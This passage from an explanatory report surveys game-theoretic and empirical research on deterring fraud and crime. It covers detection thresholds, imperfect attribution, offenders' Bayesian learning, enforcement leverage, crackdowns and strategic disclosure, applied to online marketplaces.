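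*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models criminal justice using this difference. People choose between crime and legal alternatives, as in Becker's account, and an adjudicator announces in advance how strong the evidence must be for a guilty verdict. Payoffs vary from person to person, so the crime rate falls gradually as P_D − P_F rises, and an adjudicator who wants to minimize crime maximizes the difference. Lowering the threshold slightly punishes more guilty people and more innocent people, and this reduces crime as long as it adds a larger share of the guilty than of the innocent. The best threshold is where the two shares are equal, which means that a guilty person and an innocent one are equally likely to produce evidence of that strength.

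The threshold that best deters crime doesn't depend on how common crime is. An adjudicator who wanted to avoid mistakes would demand stronger evidence when crime was rare, since most suspects would then be innocent. Jung and colleagues argue that adjusting the threshold to the crime rate weakens deterrence, because individuals don't control the crime rate of their group. The same threshold should therefore apply to groups with different crime rates. If the evidence is equally reliable for each group, the groups will also have equal false alarm and detection rates.

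The policy is hard to defend case by case. Evidence at the threshold is equally likely from the guilty and the innocent, so a person who barely crosses it is no more likely to be guilty than anyone else in the group. If 1% of users attack and the detector flags 80% of attackers and 5% of everyone else, 86% of the people punished are innocent. The adjudicator in the model accepts this because the objective counts only crimes, not wrongful punishments. An adjudicator who reconsidered each case would acquit many of these people, so the policy also requires the adjudicator to commit to it in advance.

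Jung and colleagues also consider police who choose which groups to inspect and want as many successful inspections as possible. The police shift inspections toward whichever group offends more until crime rates are equal. If the groups differ only in how strong an incentive they need to obey the law, and each additional inspection deters less than the one before, this division minimizes crime. But if each additional inspection deters more than the one before, it produces the most crime of any division, because concentrating on one group would have deterred more people. A fraud team rewarded for the number of frauds it catches could make the same mistake.

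### Knowing who attacked

A detector may notice an attack without identifying the attacker. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study this problem for cyberattacks between states. A defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it, and then decides whether to retaliate. She retaliates against a state only when she is confident enough that it attacked, because hitting an innocent state would leave her worse off.

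A potential attacker will attack if his gain exceeds the increase in his risk of retaliation, with the harm from retaliation set to 1. To calculate this increase, he subtracts each signal's probability if nobody attacks from its probability if he does, multiplies the difference by the chance that the defender responds to that signal by retaliating against him, and adds up the results. False alarms weaken deterrence both by reducing this difference and by making the defender less confident that a signal is genuine, so she retaliates less often.

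When a defender faces several potential attackers and one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that state more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then attack more often too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, taking advantage of North Korea's reputation.

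Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms or catches more attacks whose source is clear. It also improves when the defender entirely misses attacks that would otherwise have produced a signal too ambiguous to justify retaliating against the true attacker. Two other kinds of improvement can weaken deterrence.

The first is catching more attacks that are hard to attribute. In one of their examples, Iran is the defender and faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. It retaliates if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi:

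| | Missed | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the change, Israel attacks at 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 1/2. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76% probability of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates after both. After the change, many attacks that look Saudi are Israeli, and Iran can no longer retaliate after them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, which lowers the probability that such an attack is Israeli to 62%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

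The second is refining a signal that already triggers retaliation. Suppose the United States suspects North Korea whenever it sees hostile traffic from North Korean servers. Such traffic appears with probability 3/4 if North Korea attacks and 1/4 if it doesn't. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea gains a third as much from attacking as it loses from retaliation. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks with probability 1/4.

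American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code proves guilt, but failing to find it is now some evidence of innocence. At the old attack rate, traffic without the code comes from a real attack only 40% of the time, so the United States stops retaliating when the code is missing. Retaliating only when the code is found doesn't deter North Korea, because that happens in a quarter of attacks and the attacker's gain is a third. In the new equilibrium, North Korea attacks with probability 1/3.

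The mechanism is the same as in the intrusion detection model, where users who weren't flagged looked too innocent to investigate. There is a critical value here too. If investigators could find the code in more than a third of attacks, retaliating only when they found it would deter North Korea. The 2005 model already contained an example of better information hurting the inspector, since a detector only adds to what the firm knows, though Baliga and colleagues thought this result was new for inspection games.

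Commitment removes the problem in this example too. To deter North Korea before the discovery, the United States would have to promise to retaliate after 2/3 of the suspicious traffic, so it would wrongly retaliate in 1/6 of cases. After the discovery, it could promise to retaliate whenever it found the code and after 1/3 of the other suspicious traffic. That would deter just as well and halve wrongful retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that commitment improves deterrence in general, but the best policy may involve retaliating less after especially ambiguous attacks.

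### Attackers who only change form

Many models of adversarial classification leave out the decision whether to attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer who faces a filter that adds up evidence from a message's features. The spammer looks for the changes that would get each message past the filter with the least loss to him. He makes them if he would gain more than he loses, and otherwise sends the message unchanged. The designer then builds a filter that anticipates these changes. In the paper's spam experiments, such a filter could greatly outperform a standard one.

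In their model, the spammer loses something when the filter catches a message, but he cannot choose to withhold it. Malicious messages come from a fixed distribution, and he can only alter them. The filter would face just as many even if every message lost him money on average.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* lets the attacker choose any form of attack but still assumes that he is present with a fixed probability p. In equilibrium, he uses the most rewarding forms and imitates the pattern of normal behavior among them. The defender chooses at random among several thresholds so that the attacker cannot stay just below a known one. Even if the defender makes every form of attack unprofitable, the attacker is still present with probability p. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) makes the model more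 realistic for bank fraud by letting the defender be unsure of the attacker's payoffs, but it also assumes that the share of attacks is fixed.

Assuming a fixed attack volume may do little harm for spam, because a filter that only blocks cheap messages deters hardly any spammers. Where attacks take substantial resources or risk penalties, the assumption undervalues detectors that deter attacks and overvalues those that invite them.

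Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, also distinguish models in which people change their features from models in which they change their behavior. They note that most work on strategic classification is of the first kind and so leaves the share of offenders in each group fixed. In their model, people choose whether to comply, and the designer chooses the classifier and the stakes (the reward or penalty attached to its decisions). The designer first equalizes error rates between two groups, randomizing some decisions if necessary, and then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply equally often.

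The second step works because deterrence depends on (P_D − P_F)β, so a designer who has fixed the error rates can still change β. If P_D − P_F is 0.75, deterring someone who gains $150 from fraud requires a $200 penalty, and deterring someone who gains $300 requires a $400 penalty. Members of the two groups may therefore face different penalties for the same verdict, which Penn and Patty describe as a new form of unequal treatment that designers must weigh. In another 2026 paper, they extend the model of Jung and colleagues to designers with aims other than minimizing crime, and find that the best rules can be counterintuitive but are still simple to describe.

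A fraudster can change both his behavior and the form of his attacks, and the two choices interact. Suppose μ/β is 0.5 and the platform's detector flags 80% of attackers, so that 0.7% of users attack. If fraudsters learn to rewrite their listings and the detection rate drops to 45%, which is below the critical value, the attack rate rises to 16%. It would be 10% with no detector.

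## Repeated play: what being caught changes

The fraudster in the games above knows the detection probability p and makes only one choice, so being caught comes too late to affect that choice. Most fraudsters come back, and by then being caught may have changed their estimate of p, lost them an account they needed, or led the platform to watch them more closely.

### What a catch teaches

A new fraudster has to guess p and correct the guess from experience. Suppose he starts as if he had already seen ten attempts and one catch, so he puts the risk at 10%. After n attempts of his own, k of which the platform caught, his estimate is

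(1 + k)/(10 + n).

Statisticians call this starting point a Beta(1, 9) distribution, and the formula follows from Bayes' rule for revising probabilities. If the platform catches his first attempt, his estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If it instead misses his first 40 attempts, his estimate falls to 2%, and a catch on the next attempt raises it only to about 4%.

Suppose attacking is profitable as long as the risk of being caught is below 15%. A fraudster's first catch then stops him only if it comes within his first three attempts. If the platform really catches just 5% of attacks, 14% of beginners stop this way, even though they would have profited by continuing. They never find out, because they gather no more evidence once they stop. A fraudster who underestimates the risk keeps attacking, and later catches correct his estimate. A platform can exploit the effect of early catches by checking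 new accounts most closely. If it caught half of all first, second and third attempts, 88% of beginners would stop, but honest newcomers would face more false alarms.

*Perceived Risk and Social Control*, a study of whether sanctions deter, argues that people who break the law without getting caught may lower their estimate of the risk of being caught. This makes surveys hard to interpret. If offenders report a low risk of arrest, that belief may have led them to offend, or they may have formed it after getting away with an offense.

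### A test on young offenders

*Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) used repeated interviews to follow these beliefs over time. The data came from the Pathways to Desistance study, and *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) describes its design. Researchers recruited 1,354 young people, aged 16 on average, from Philadelphia and the Phoenix area. Courts had found them responsible for serious offences, mostly felonies. The researchers interviewed them every six months for three years and then annually until the seventh year, reaching about 90% each time. They asked about crimes the police had never discovered and checked official arrest records.

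The researchers could therefore compare each person's arrests with the number of crimes he admitted to. Anwar and Loughran treated the ratio of arrests to crimes as the signal from which offenders learn. They found that, for someone who had committed one crime, being arrested raised his perceived probability of getting caught by 6.3 percent compared with not being arrested. More experienced offenders responded less, as the formula predicts.

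The response is small. For a beginner with the Beta(1, 9) estimate, the perceived risk after a first attempt is 18% if the platform catches it and 9% if it doesn't, a gap of nine percentage points. If the 6.3% is also in percentage points, these offenders behaved as if they started with about 15 attempts' worth of evidence. If it is a proportional increase, they behaved as if they started with even more.

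An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of committing crimes for money, though perhaps by slightly less. Loughran and colleagues, however, summarize the same research as showing that an arrest affects perceptions only for the type of crime involved. If beliefs carry over from one type of crime to another, a platform's crackdown on phone fraud may also discourage ticket fraud, but if they don't, phone fraudsters have a reason to switch to ticket fraud.

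Deterrence also requires that people who see more risk offend less. Loughran and colleagues report that in the Pathways data, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose from 30% to 90%, and fell faster above that. Below 30%, offending didn't vary with perceived risk, so an offender whose estimate rises from 10% to 18% after being caught would be expected to offend as much as before. These are associations in self-reported behavior, so the 30% figure can't be assumed to apply to online fraud.

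Treating offenders more severely after they were caught had no clear effect on reoffending. Those sent to institutions averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation, but courts had sent the riskier offenders to institutions. When the researchers compared similar offenders, the difference essentially disappeared. Longer stays didn't reduce reoffending either.

### Learning from other people

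Most potential attackers have no record of their own to learn from. In Becker's account, they all know the true p. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah, 1991) instead analyzes how people form their perceptions and how those perceptions affect crime over time. In the 1990 working paper of the same title, people learn largely from acquaintances and their own experience, so past crime rates influence present choices by determining what there is to learn.

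Suppose the true risk of being caught is 5% and attacking is worthwhile when the risk is below 8%. Someone who knows no fraudsters keeps his initial estimate of 10% and stays honest. Someone whose friends have made 40 attempts and been caught twice uses the formula above to estimate the risk at 3/50, or 6%, and attacks. The two face the same gains, penalties and detector. The second person's friends then learn from his attempts, so fraud can persist in one group and never start in another. Sah's model offers this kind of explanation for why groups in similar economic circumstances can have different crime rates.

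*Crime and Social Interactions (1996)* gives some support to the idea that offenders influence one another. To explain why crime rates differ so much between cities, its model lets people's decisions depend on those of others. The measured influence is strongest for petty crimes such as larceny and car theft and almost negligible for murder and rape. But the measure cannot distinguish between learning that the risk is low, learning how to steal a car, and simply copying friends.

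General deterrence also depends on who hears about a catch, because attackers learn from one another. When a platform bans a member of a busy forum, hundreds of others might revise their estimates of the chance of being caught, whereas banning a fraudster who works alone may not change anyone else's estimate. The platform's choice of what to reveal is therefore part of its defense.

### A future to lose

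The risk of being caught can also deter an attacker who would lose something he wants to keep. Suppose an undetected fraud earns μ = 10 and the seller's account is worth 50 to him because of the honest sales he expects to make. If caught, he loses the 10 and the account, so β = 60, and fraud stops paying once p passes 1/6. If he can buy an equivalent account for 1, β falls to 11 and the threshold rises to 10/11, or 91%, even though the platform imposes the same ban.

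Honest income makes the account valuable here, and future fraud can't replace it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* suggests that the cost of detection can represent the attacks an exposed attacker can no longer make. However, the better detection is, the less those future attacks are worth. A seller who only cheats and cannot replace his account completes an average of (1 − p)/p frauds before the platform catches him, where p is the chance of catching each fraud. The account is worth 90 to him when p is 10%, but only 10 when p is 50%.

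The expected cost of losing the account is this value times p, or p × 10(1 − p)/p = 10(1 − p), which equals what an attack earns on average. A fraudster who doesn't mind waiting is therefore indifferent between attacking today and attacking later, and one who prefers money sooner attacks today. The risk of losing future frauds never makes him give up fraud, however good the detector is.

The prospect of a ban can change how an attacker behaves. Suppose a modest fraud earns 10 with a 10% risk of being caught, a bold one earns 15 with a 20% risk, and a caught fraud earns nothing. For a single attempt, the bold fraud is better, averaging 12 against 9. But if the attacker continues until the platform bans him, modest frauds earn an average of 90 in total and bold ones only 60. So he chooses modest frauds, and the platform faces smaller frauds over a longer period.

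Offline offenders also seem to respond to arrest according to what they have to lose. Loughran and colleagues cite research on domestic violence in Milwaukee in which arrest reduced later violence among offenders who were married and employed, and increased it among those who were neither. The result fits the account example, though the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

The value of an account does little to deter sellers who are about to leave the platform. An account worth 50 to a seller who expects years of business is worth nothing to one who is closing his shop, so he may finish with a round of fraudulent sales. Account value also doesn't deter someone who has stolen the account, because its honest income belongs to somebody else.

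A platform can give sellers something to lose by requiring a deposit or holding back payments. With μ = 10, a deposit of 10 lowers the threshold from nearly 100% to 50%, and a deposit of 90 lowers it to 10%. Unlike reputation, a deposit is as large a loss for a newcomer as for an established seller. But honest newcomers must put up the deposit too, and some will go elsewhere.

### Harsher treatment after a catch

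A platform can also respond to a catch by checking the person it caught more often. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage when Penalties Are Restricted*, used this idea to explain a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied a significant part of the time. In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between the groups based on past inspection results.

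Take a marketplace version with a lenient group and a strict one:

- In the lenient group, the platform checks a seller in 10% of periods. If it finds fraud, he loses the gain of 10 and moves to the strict group.
- In the strict group, it checks him in 40% of periods. If it finds fraud, he loses the gain, pays a fine of 10 and stays there.
- If a check in the strict group finds him honest, he returns to the lenient group with some probability u.

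Without the chance of release, the strict group wouldn't deter anyone, because fraud there still earns 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2 per period. But a seller who cheats in the lenient group earns 9 per period. If he can return to that group only by being honest, it may be worth giving up the 2. Harrington called this additional incentive "leverage."

A patient seller then cheats in the lenient group and behaves in the strict one. He spends a share 0.4u/(0.1 + 0.4u) of his time in the lenient group, and he follows this plan if that share times 9 exceeds 2. Lowering u keeps him honest for longer until he decides that release isn't worth the wait:

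| Chance of release after a clean check (u) | Share of periods in which he cheats | Share of periods in which the platform checks him |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 16% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 29% | 31% |
| 5% | 100% | 40% |

With the same penalties and a single group, the platform would have to check 50% of the time to deter him, and at any lower rate he would cheat in every period. Using two groups therefore deters some cheating on a budget that would otherwise deter none. It doesn't eliminate fraud, because cheating in the lenient group has to remain profitable to make release attractive.

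The best u also depends on the seller. One who makes 18 from each fraud would ignore the offer at u = 10% and cheat all the time, but would accept it at u = 25%. A platform that doesn't know which sellers it has may choose the wrong u. Raymond (1999) reconsiders Harrington's results in a paper with the same title, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. It makes the more general point that those results depend heavily on all firms being identical and having known compliance costs, and may not hold when these assumptions are relaxed.

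Regulators' records alone cannot establish that leverage explains the puzzle. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes that the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others, which would also produce weak enforcement and frequent compliance. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in the laboratory by moving participants between two inspection groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, which they attribute to bounded rationality, meaning that people make mistakes in working out their best choice. In the example above, such participants wouldn't all switch from honesty to constant fraud as u fell past about 7%.

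Online, the scheme also needs a rule for newcomers. If new accounts start in the lenient group and cost 1, a fraudster in the strict group can escape it immediately by buying a new account. The platform can prevent this by starting everyone in the strict group and requiring accounts to earn leniency. Owners of established accounts then have more to lose, but honest beginners face more checks.

### When attacks outrun the investigators

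So far the platform has chosen p for each group. In practice a review team may only be able to handle a fixed number of cases, so p falls as attacks rise. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer argued in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) that high and low levels of offending can both persist in this situation, and that concentrated enforcement can move offending from the high level to the low one.

Suppose 100 fraudsters can each attack once a month, and a team can investigate 20 attacks a month. Each fraudster attacks if he expects the chance of being investigated to be below 50%. If all of them attack, the chance is 20%, so they continue. If none do, anyone who attacked alone would certainly be investigated, so nobody starts. The chance is exactly 50% when there are 40 attacks. Above that number, more fraudsters join because each additional attack lowers the risk for the others. Below it, each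 fraudster who stops raises the risk for those who remain.

Under this arrangement, a temporary increase in staff has a lasting effect. If the platform borrows enough staff to investigate 51 attacks a month, p exceeds 50% even when everyone attacks, and the fraudsters stop. The platform can then return the extra staff. It must keep the original 20, even though they now have no attacks to investigate, because they keep p high for anyone who tries again.

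The platform can achieve the same result without extra staff by concentrating its 20 investigations a month, which would deter no one if spread evenly. Suppose it tells 39 of the fraudsters that it will investigate their attacks before anyone else's. They face a 20/39, or 51%, risk of investigation, and stop. The team is then free to give the same warning to another 39 the next month and to the last 22 in the third. The earlier groups stay at the front of the queue, but the team spends no time on them as long as they don't attack.

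If everyone reasons far enough ahead, even one investigation a month could deter every fraudster. The platform ranks the fraudsters and promises to investigate the highest-ranked person who attacks. The person at the top knows the platform would investigate him, so he stops. The next person knows this and stops too, and so on down the list. This scheme is fragile because a few people at the top who attack regardless would use up the team's time, leaving none to investigate anyone below them. The platform would have to remove those people by other means or move them down the list. It also has to recognize a fraudster who returns under a new name.

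If a classifier blocks attacks automatically, the chance of catching each one, p, doesn't fall as attacks rise, so this source of multiple attack levels disappears. If it sends flagged items to human reviewers, false alarms take up part of the queue. Suppose the detector flags every attack but also 60 honest listings a month, and the reviewers pick 20 flagged items at random. A lone fraudster then has only a 20/61, or 33%, chance of being caught, so fraud spreads from zero. If the platform cuts the false alarms to 30, his risk rises to 65%, and a low level of fraud becomes stable. But if all 100 fraudsters were already attacking, the same cut would raise p only from 13% to 15%, and the platform would still need a crackdown to reach that low level.

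### A patient defender

The defender also learns and plans. In the two-by-two game, a platform that couldn't commit to an investigation rate lost 1 per user, twice as much as one that could. Luciano Andreozzi (2010) studied an inspector who plays for the long run against a population that learns. Such an inspector may have reason to investigate more than this month's results would justify.

Extending the earlier example shows how much a platform can gain from patience. Investigation costs 1 per user, an attack does damage of 10, and 10% of users attack. Suppose users adjust gradually, so that the share who attack falls by one percentage point a month if the platform investigates everyone, stays constant if it investigates half its users, and rises by one point a month if it investigates no one.

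Investigating everyone costs 1 per user and prevents all damage. The platform was already losing 1, so starting a campaign of full investigation adds no cost. Five months later, 5% of users attack. If the platform then returned to investigating half of them, its monthly loss would be 0.5 for investigations and 0.25 for missed attacks. Another month of full investigation would cost 0.25 more than that but save 0.05 in every later month, so the platform would recover the extra cost in five months. For the last percentage point of attackers, recovering it would take nine months. A manager who looks only three months ahead would stop the campaign with about 7% of users still attacking, while one who looks a year ahead would continue until no users attacked.

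The patient platform also has little reason to investigate less afterwards. If it skips investigations for one month, it saves 0.5 and loses 0.05 to new attacks. Reversing the rise in attacks takes a month of full investigation, which costs 0.5 more than usual, so the platform ends up 0.05 worse off. Its long-term interest is therefore enough to keep it investigating, without the binding promise that the one-shot game required.

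This depends on how quickly users notice a change. When nobody attacks, nobody gets caught, and users have little evidence about whether the platform is still investigating. The platform could then save money by investigating less for some time before a newcomer attacked and told others. Slow learning also makes campaigns less attractive, because each month of full investigation reduces attacks by less.

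### Attackers who mislead the defender

The platform in this example knows what attackers gain. A platform without this knowledge can try different policies and observe how attackers respond, but a fraudster who understands this may act against his immediate interest to mislead it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study how a defender should learn from such attackers. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the other responds, as under inspector leadership.

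One of their applications is a security game, in which a defender divides protection among several targets and an attacker chooses one to strike. Suppose a successful fraud earns 10 with phones, 8 with tickets and 4 with books, and a caught fraud earns nothing. The platform has enough reviewers to check all the listings in one category. Its best division is to check 56% of phone listings, 44% of ticket listings and no book listings. The fraudster then earns 4.4 on average from either phones or tickets, and so prefers both to books, which earn 4.

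If the platform doesn't know these gains, it can learn from where attacks occur. An attack on a category suggests that the category needs at least as much protection as it has. If the platform tries checking 60% of phones and 40% of tickets, the fraudster's best choice is tickets, worth 4.8. If he attacks books instead, he gives up 0.8, but the platform may conclude that books need protection and move reviewers away from phones and tickets.

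Whether deceiving the platform is worthwhile depends on how soon it reacts. Suppose the fraudster values a payoff next week at 90% of the same payoff today, and the deception will earn him an extra 1 on a single later occasion. If the platform moves its reviewers within a week, that extra 1 is worth 0.9 today, and he deceives the platform. If the platform takes three weeks to react, the extra 1 is worth only 0.73, and he attacks tickets.

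Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a general method. They measure payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and let γ be the weight an attacker gives to the next round compared with the present one. If the defender ignores each response for D rounds, everything the attacker can gain from influencing it is worth at most

γᴰ/(1 − γ).

The attacker will not sacrifice more than this to mislead the defender. Setting the delay D to T log(T/ε), rounded up, keeps the sacrifice below ε, where T = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds the attacker cares about. With ε = 0.05, this gives a delay of 53 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 761 rounds for γ = 0.99.

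A delay limits deception but doesn't eliminate it, so the defender also needs a learning method that tolerates small lies. The paper's method for security games leaves a margin of error each time it raises its estimate of the protection a target needs. After testing a policy, the defender uses the best policy found so far until it can safely use the test result. If the defender doesn't know how patient the attacker is, it can run several versions of the method with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine what they learn.

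The paper measures performance by regret, the total payoff the defender loses compared with using the best fixed policy from the start against an attacker who responds honestly. In security games, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a fixed amount that depends on the attacker's patience. Learning is much slower in strategic classification, where people alter their features in response to the classifier. The regret bound there grows with the number of rounds to the power 3/4. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

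The security game assumes that the attacker attacks a target in every round, so the defender learns how to limit the damage but not how to deter him. The analysis also considers a single long-lived attacker who knows the learning algorithm. That may describe an organized fraud ring, but thousands of small fraudsters have less reason to mislead the platform because each has little influence on what the platform learns.

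A slow response also does harm that the model leaves out. If fraudsters discover wording that the detector misses, a platform that waits 53 rounds to retrain lets them use it for all 53. The platform can retrain sooner if attackers don't expect to stay long. If catches permanently remove half of the attackers each round, γ is at most 0.5, and a delay of 8 rounds is enough for the same ε. A fraudster who can replace his account for 1 isn't permanently removed, so he doesn't have this reason to discount later rounds.

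## Theory: announcing, hiding or delaying detection

A detector cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists. But an attacker who notices he was caught learns something about what the detector catches. If a marketplace deletes a fraudster's listing for a phone, he learns that fraud is risky and may stop. He also learns that the marketplace detected this listing, which helps him write one that is harder to detect.

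The platform can separate the two kinds of information to some extent by publishing its overall detection rate without revealing what the detector looks for. A visible block reveals both, because it concerns a particular item. The platform therefore has to decide what to announce, what to hide and how soon to let attackers know they have been caught.

### Twenty patrols for a hundred roads

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding drivers to work out how much pupils should know about a test in advance. If the police place 20 patrols at random on 100 equally busy roads and keep the locations secret, a driver on any road faces a 20% risk of being caught. If a 15% risk is enough to make drivers obey the speed limit, secrecy prevents speeding on every road. If the police named the patrolled roads, drivers would know they could safely speed on the other 80.

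If drivers obey only when the chance of a patrol on their road is at least 25%, secret patrols deter nobody. The police can instead announce that all 20 patrols will be somewhere on 80 named roads. The risk on those roads rises from 20% to 25%, so drivers slow down there and speed only on the other 20 roads. The police still hide which of the 80 roads have a patrol at any moment.

Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated when the desired behavior is burdensome. For pupils who find learning hard, that means announcing exactly what the test will cover, so that they learn at least that much.

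The fraudster who earns $200 and loses only a $30 account when banned is deterred only if his risk of being caught is at least μ/β, which is 87%. If the platform can review only 20% of listings by hand, secret random reviews don't deter him. It could deter him in categories that make up 23% of listings by announcing that it will concentrate its reviews there. If the platform held a $770 deposit that he would also lose when banned, β would rise to $1,000 and μ/β would fall to 20%, so secret random reviews would be just enough to deter him everywhere.

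### Attackers with different thresholds

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, study police who want to minimize crime but cannot tell who is prone to it. Suppose half of all drivers obey at a risk of 5% and the other half only at 25%. With the same 20 patrols, the police could choose among these policies:

| Policy | Risk to drivers | Drivers who obey |
|---|---|---|
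| Secret patrols everywhere | 20% on all roads | 50% |
| Patrols on 80 named roads only | 25% on 80 roads, none on 20 | 80% |
| Most patrols on 75 named roads, a few elsewhere | 25% on 75 roads, 5% on 25 | 87.5% |

Eeckhout and colleagues point out that Lazear's scheme leaves the unannounced part unchecked, which is usually not the best policy. They prove that, apart from special cases, the police need at most two levels of enforcement. If each increase in the risk of being caught deters fewer people than the one before, the police should apply a single level to everyone. Crackdowns help when a low risk deters few people and a somewhat higher one deters many more.

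Crackdowns also let the police measure deterrence. When they receive more resources, their best response is to extend the crackdown to more roads without changing the risk on either kind of road. In the example, raising the risk on a road from 5% to 25% takes a fifth of a patrol and deters half of its drivers. One extra patrol therefore extends the crackdown to five more roads and deters another 2.5% of all drivers. The police can calculate this from the two speeding rates they already observe.

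Eeckhout and colleagues applied the theory to the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where the police announced radar controls in newspapers, on the radio and online. Each announcement named a section of highway and a six-hour period, but not the direction or exact location of the radar. On the two main highways, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of being monitored from 1–2% to 20–24%. Speeding fell by 2% to 19%, depending on the highway and the statistical model.

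The police more than doubled the number of tickets between 2000 and 2002. As the theory predicts, they announced about five times as many controls, while the risk during each control stayed roughly the same. But this doesn't show that announcements reduced total speeding compared with spreading the same effort evenly. The data contain only two levels of risk, so they can't be used to determine how drivers would have responded to a level in between.

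The Belgian police could also issue only a limited number of tickets, because each had to be processed. This limit can make crackdowns worthwhile even when a limit on patrol hours wouldn't, because warned drivers speed less and use up fewer tickets. A platform faces a similar limit if its detector takes few resources to run but its staff must handle every ban.

*Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior* (Hernández, Neeman and Zultan, 2023) tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants could take a safe payment of 5 points or choose a gamble that stood for breaking a rule. The risk of a sanction was either 60% throughout or split into a higher and a lower risk that averaged 60%. Participants learned the risks from experience, and in the split version a flashing color showed which one applied.

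| Gamble pays if not sanctioned / if sanctioned | Risk above which the safe payment is better on average | Violations without splitting | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 / −10 | 75% | 59% | Fewer violations |
| +30 / −30 | 42% | 33% | None |
| +10 / −50 | 8% | 12% | More violations |

Splitting helped only when a constant 60% risk was too low to deter someone who cared about average winnings, as in Lazear's example. When a small risk would have been enough to deter them, lowering the risk in some rounds led to violations.

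### Telling drivers less than the whole truth

*How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2022) models a city that can send drivers messages about enforcement. A driver parks illegally if she thinks the risk of a sanction is below one third. An inspector is nearby only a quarter of the time, so if the city says nothing, she always parks illegally. If the city truthfully tells her whether an inspector is nearby, it deters her a quarter of the time.

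The city can do better by being vague. Suppose an inspector is nearby on 3 of 12 occasions. The city sends the message "high enforcement" on those 3 and on 6 of the other 9, and "enforcement as usual" on the remaining 3. A driver who receives the "high" message knows that the chance of an inspector being nearby is 3 in 9, or one third, so she doesn't park. The city deters her on 9 of the 12 occasions, compared with 3 under full disclosure and none under silence.

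This approach is called Bayesian persuasion because the driver uses Bayes' rule to interpret each message and the city chooses its messages accordingly. The city gains by not using more risk than it needs to deter her. With full disclosure, she faces a 100% risk whenever the city reports an inspector, which is three times what is needed.

Hernández and Neeman extend the analysis to many locations and an uncertain number of inspectors. The best policy announces where the inspectors patrol but hides how many there are. Suppose the police in Lazear's example have 10 patrols on half of all days and 30 on the others, and drivers obey if the risk of meeting a patrol is at least 25%. If the police reveal the number each morning, they can deter drivers on 40 roads on days with 10 patrols and on all 100 roads on days with 30, an average of 70. If they keep the number secret and always name the same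 80 roads, drivers there face an average risk of 25% and obey every day.

A marketplace could likewise say that it is reviewing ticket listings closely this week without saying how many reviewers it has. Hernández and Neeman note that such messages suit behavior that doesn't easily move elsewhere. They also depend on attackers being unable to see enforcement for themselves. Anyone who sees a police car on the corner knows that the risk there is high, and a fraudster can check the platform's claims in much the same way by posting test listings.

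### Keeping the announcement honest

These models all require people to believe the defender. In Eeckhout and colleagues' model, the police commit to a level of enforcement for each group and tell people truthfully which group they are in. The Belgian police fixed their schedule at least a month ahead and appear to have carried out every control they planned.

Some criminologists have recommended deception instead. In the version that Eeckhout and colleagues describe, the police publicize a crackdown and then secretly scale it back, hoping that offenders will keep overestimating the risk. The bluff loses its effect if the police use it too often. Speeding on other Belgian roads did not fall on the days of announced crackdowns, which is evidence against the idea that announcements make drivers more alert in general. Drivers could still stay wary on the same road after a crackdown ends.

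The parking city doesn't have to lie, but it must keep to its mixture of messages. Once drivers trust the "high" message, the city would like to send it every time. If it did, the message would carry no information, the risk after it would be a quarter, and everyone would park. Hernández and Neeman argue that the fear of losing credibility would restrain the city. Drivers could check by counting messages, since the city should send "as usual" a quarter of the time. A city that wanted revenue from fines would instead be tempted to send "as usual" when an inspector was waiting.

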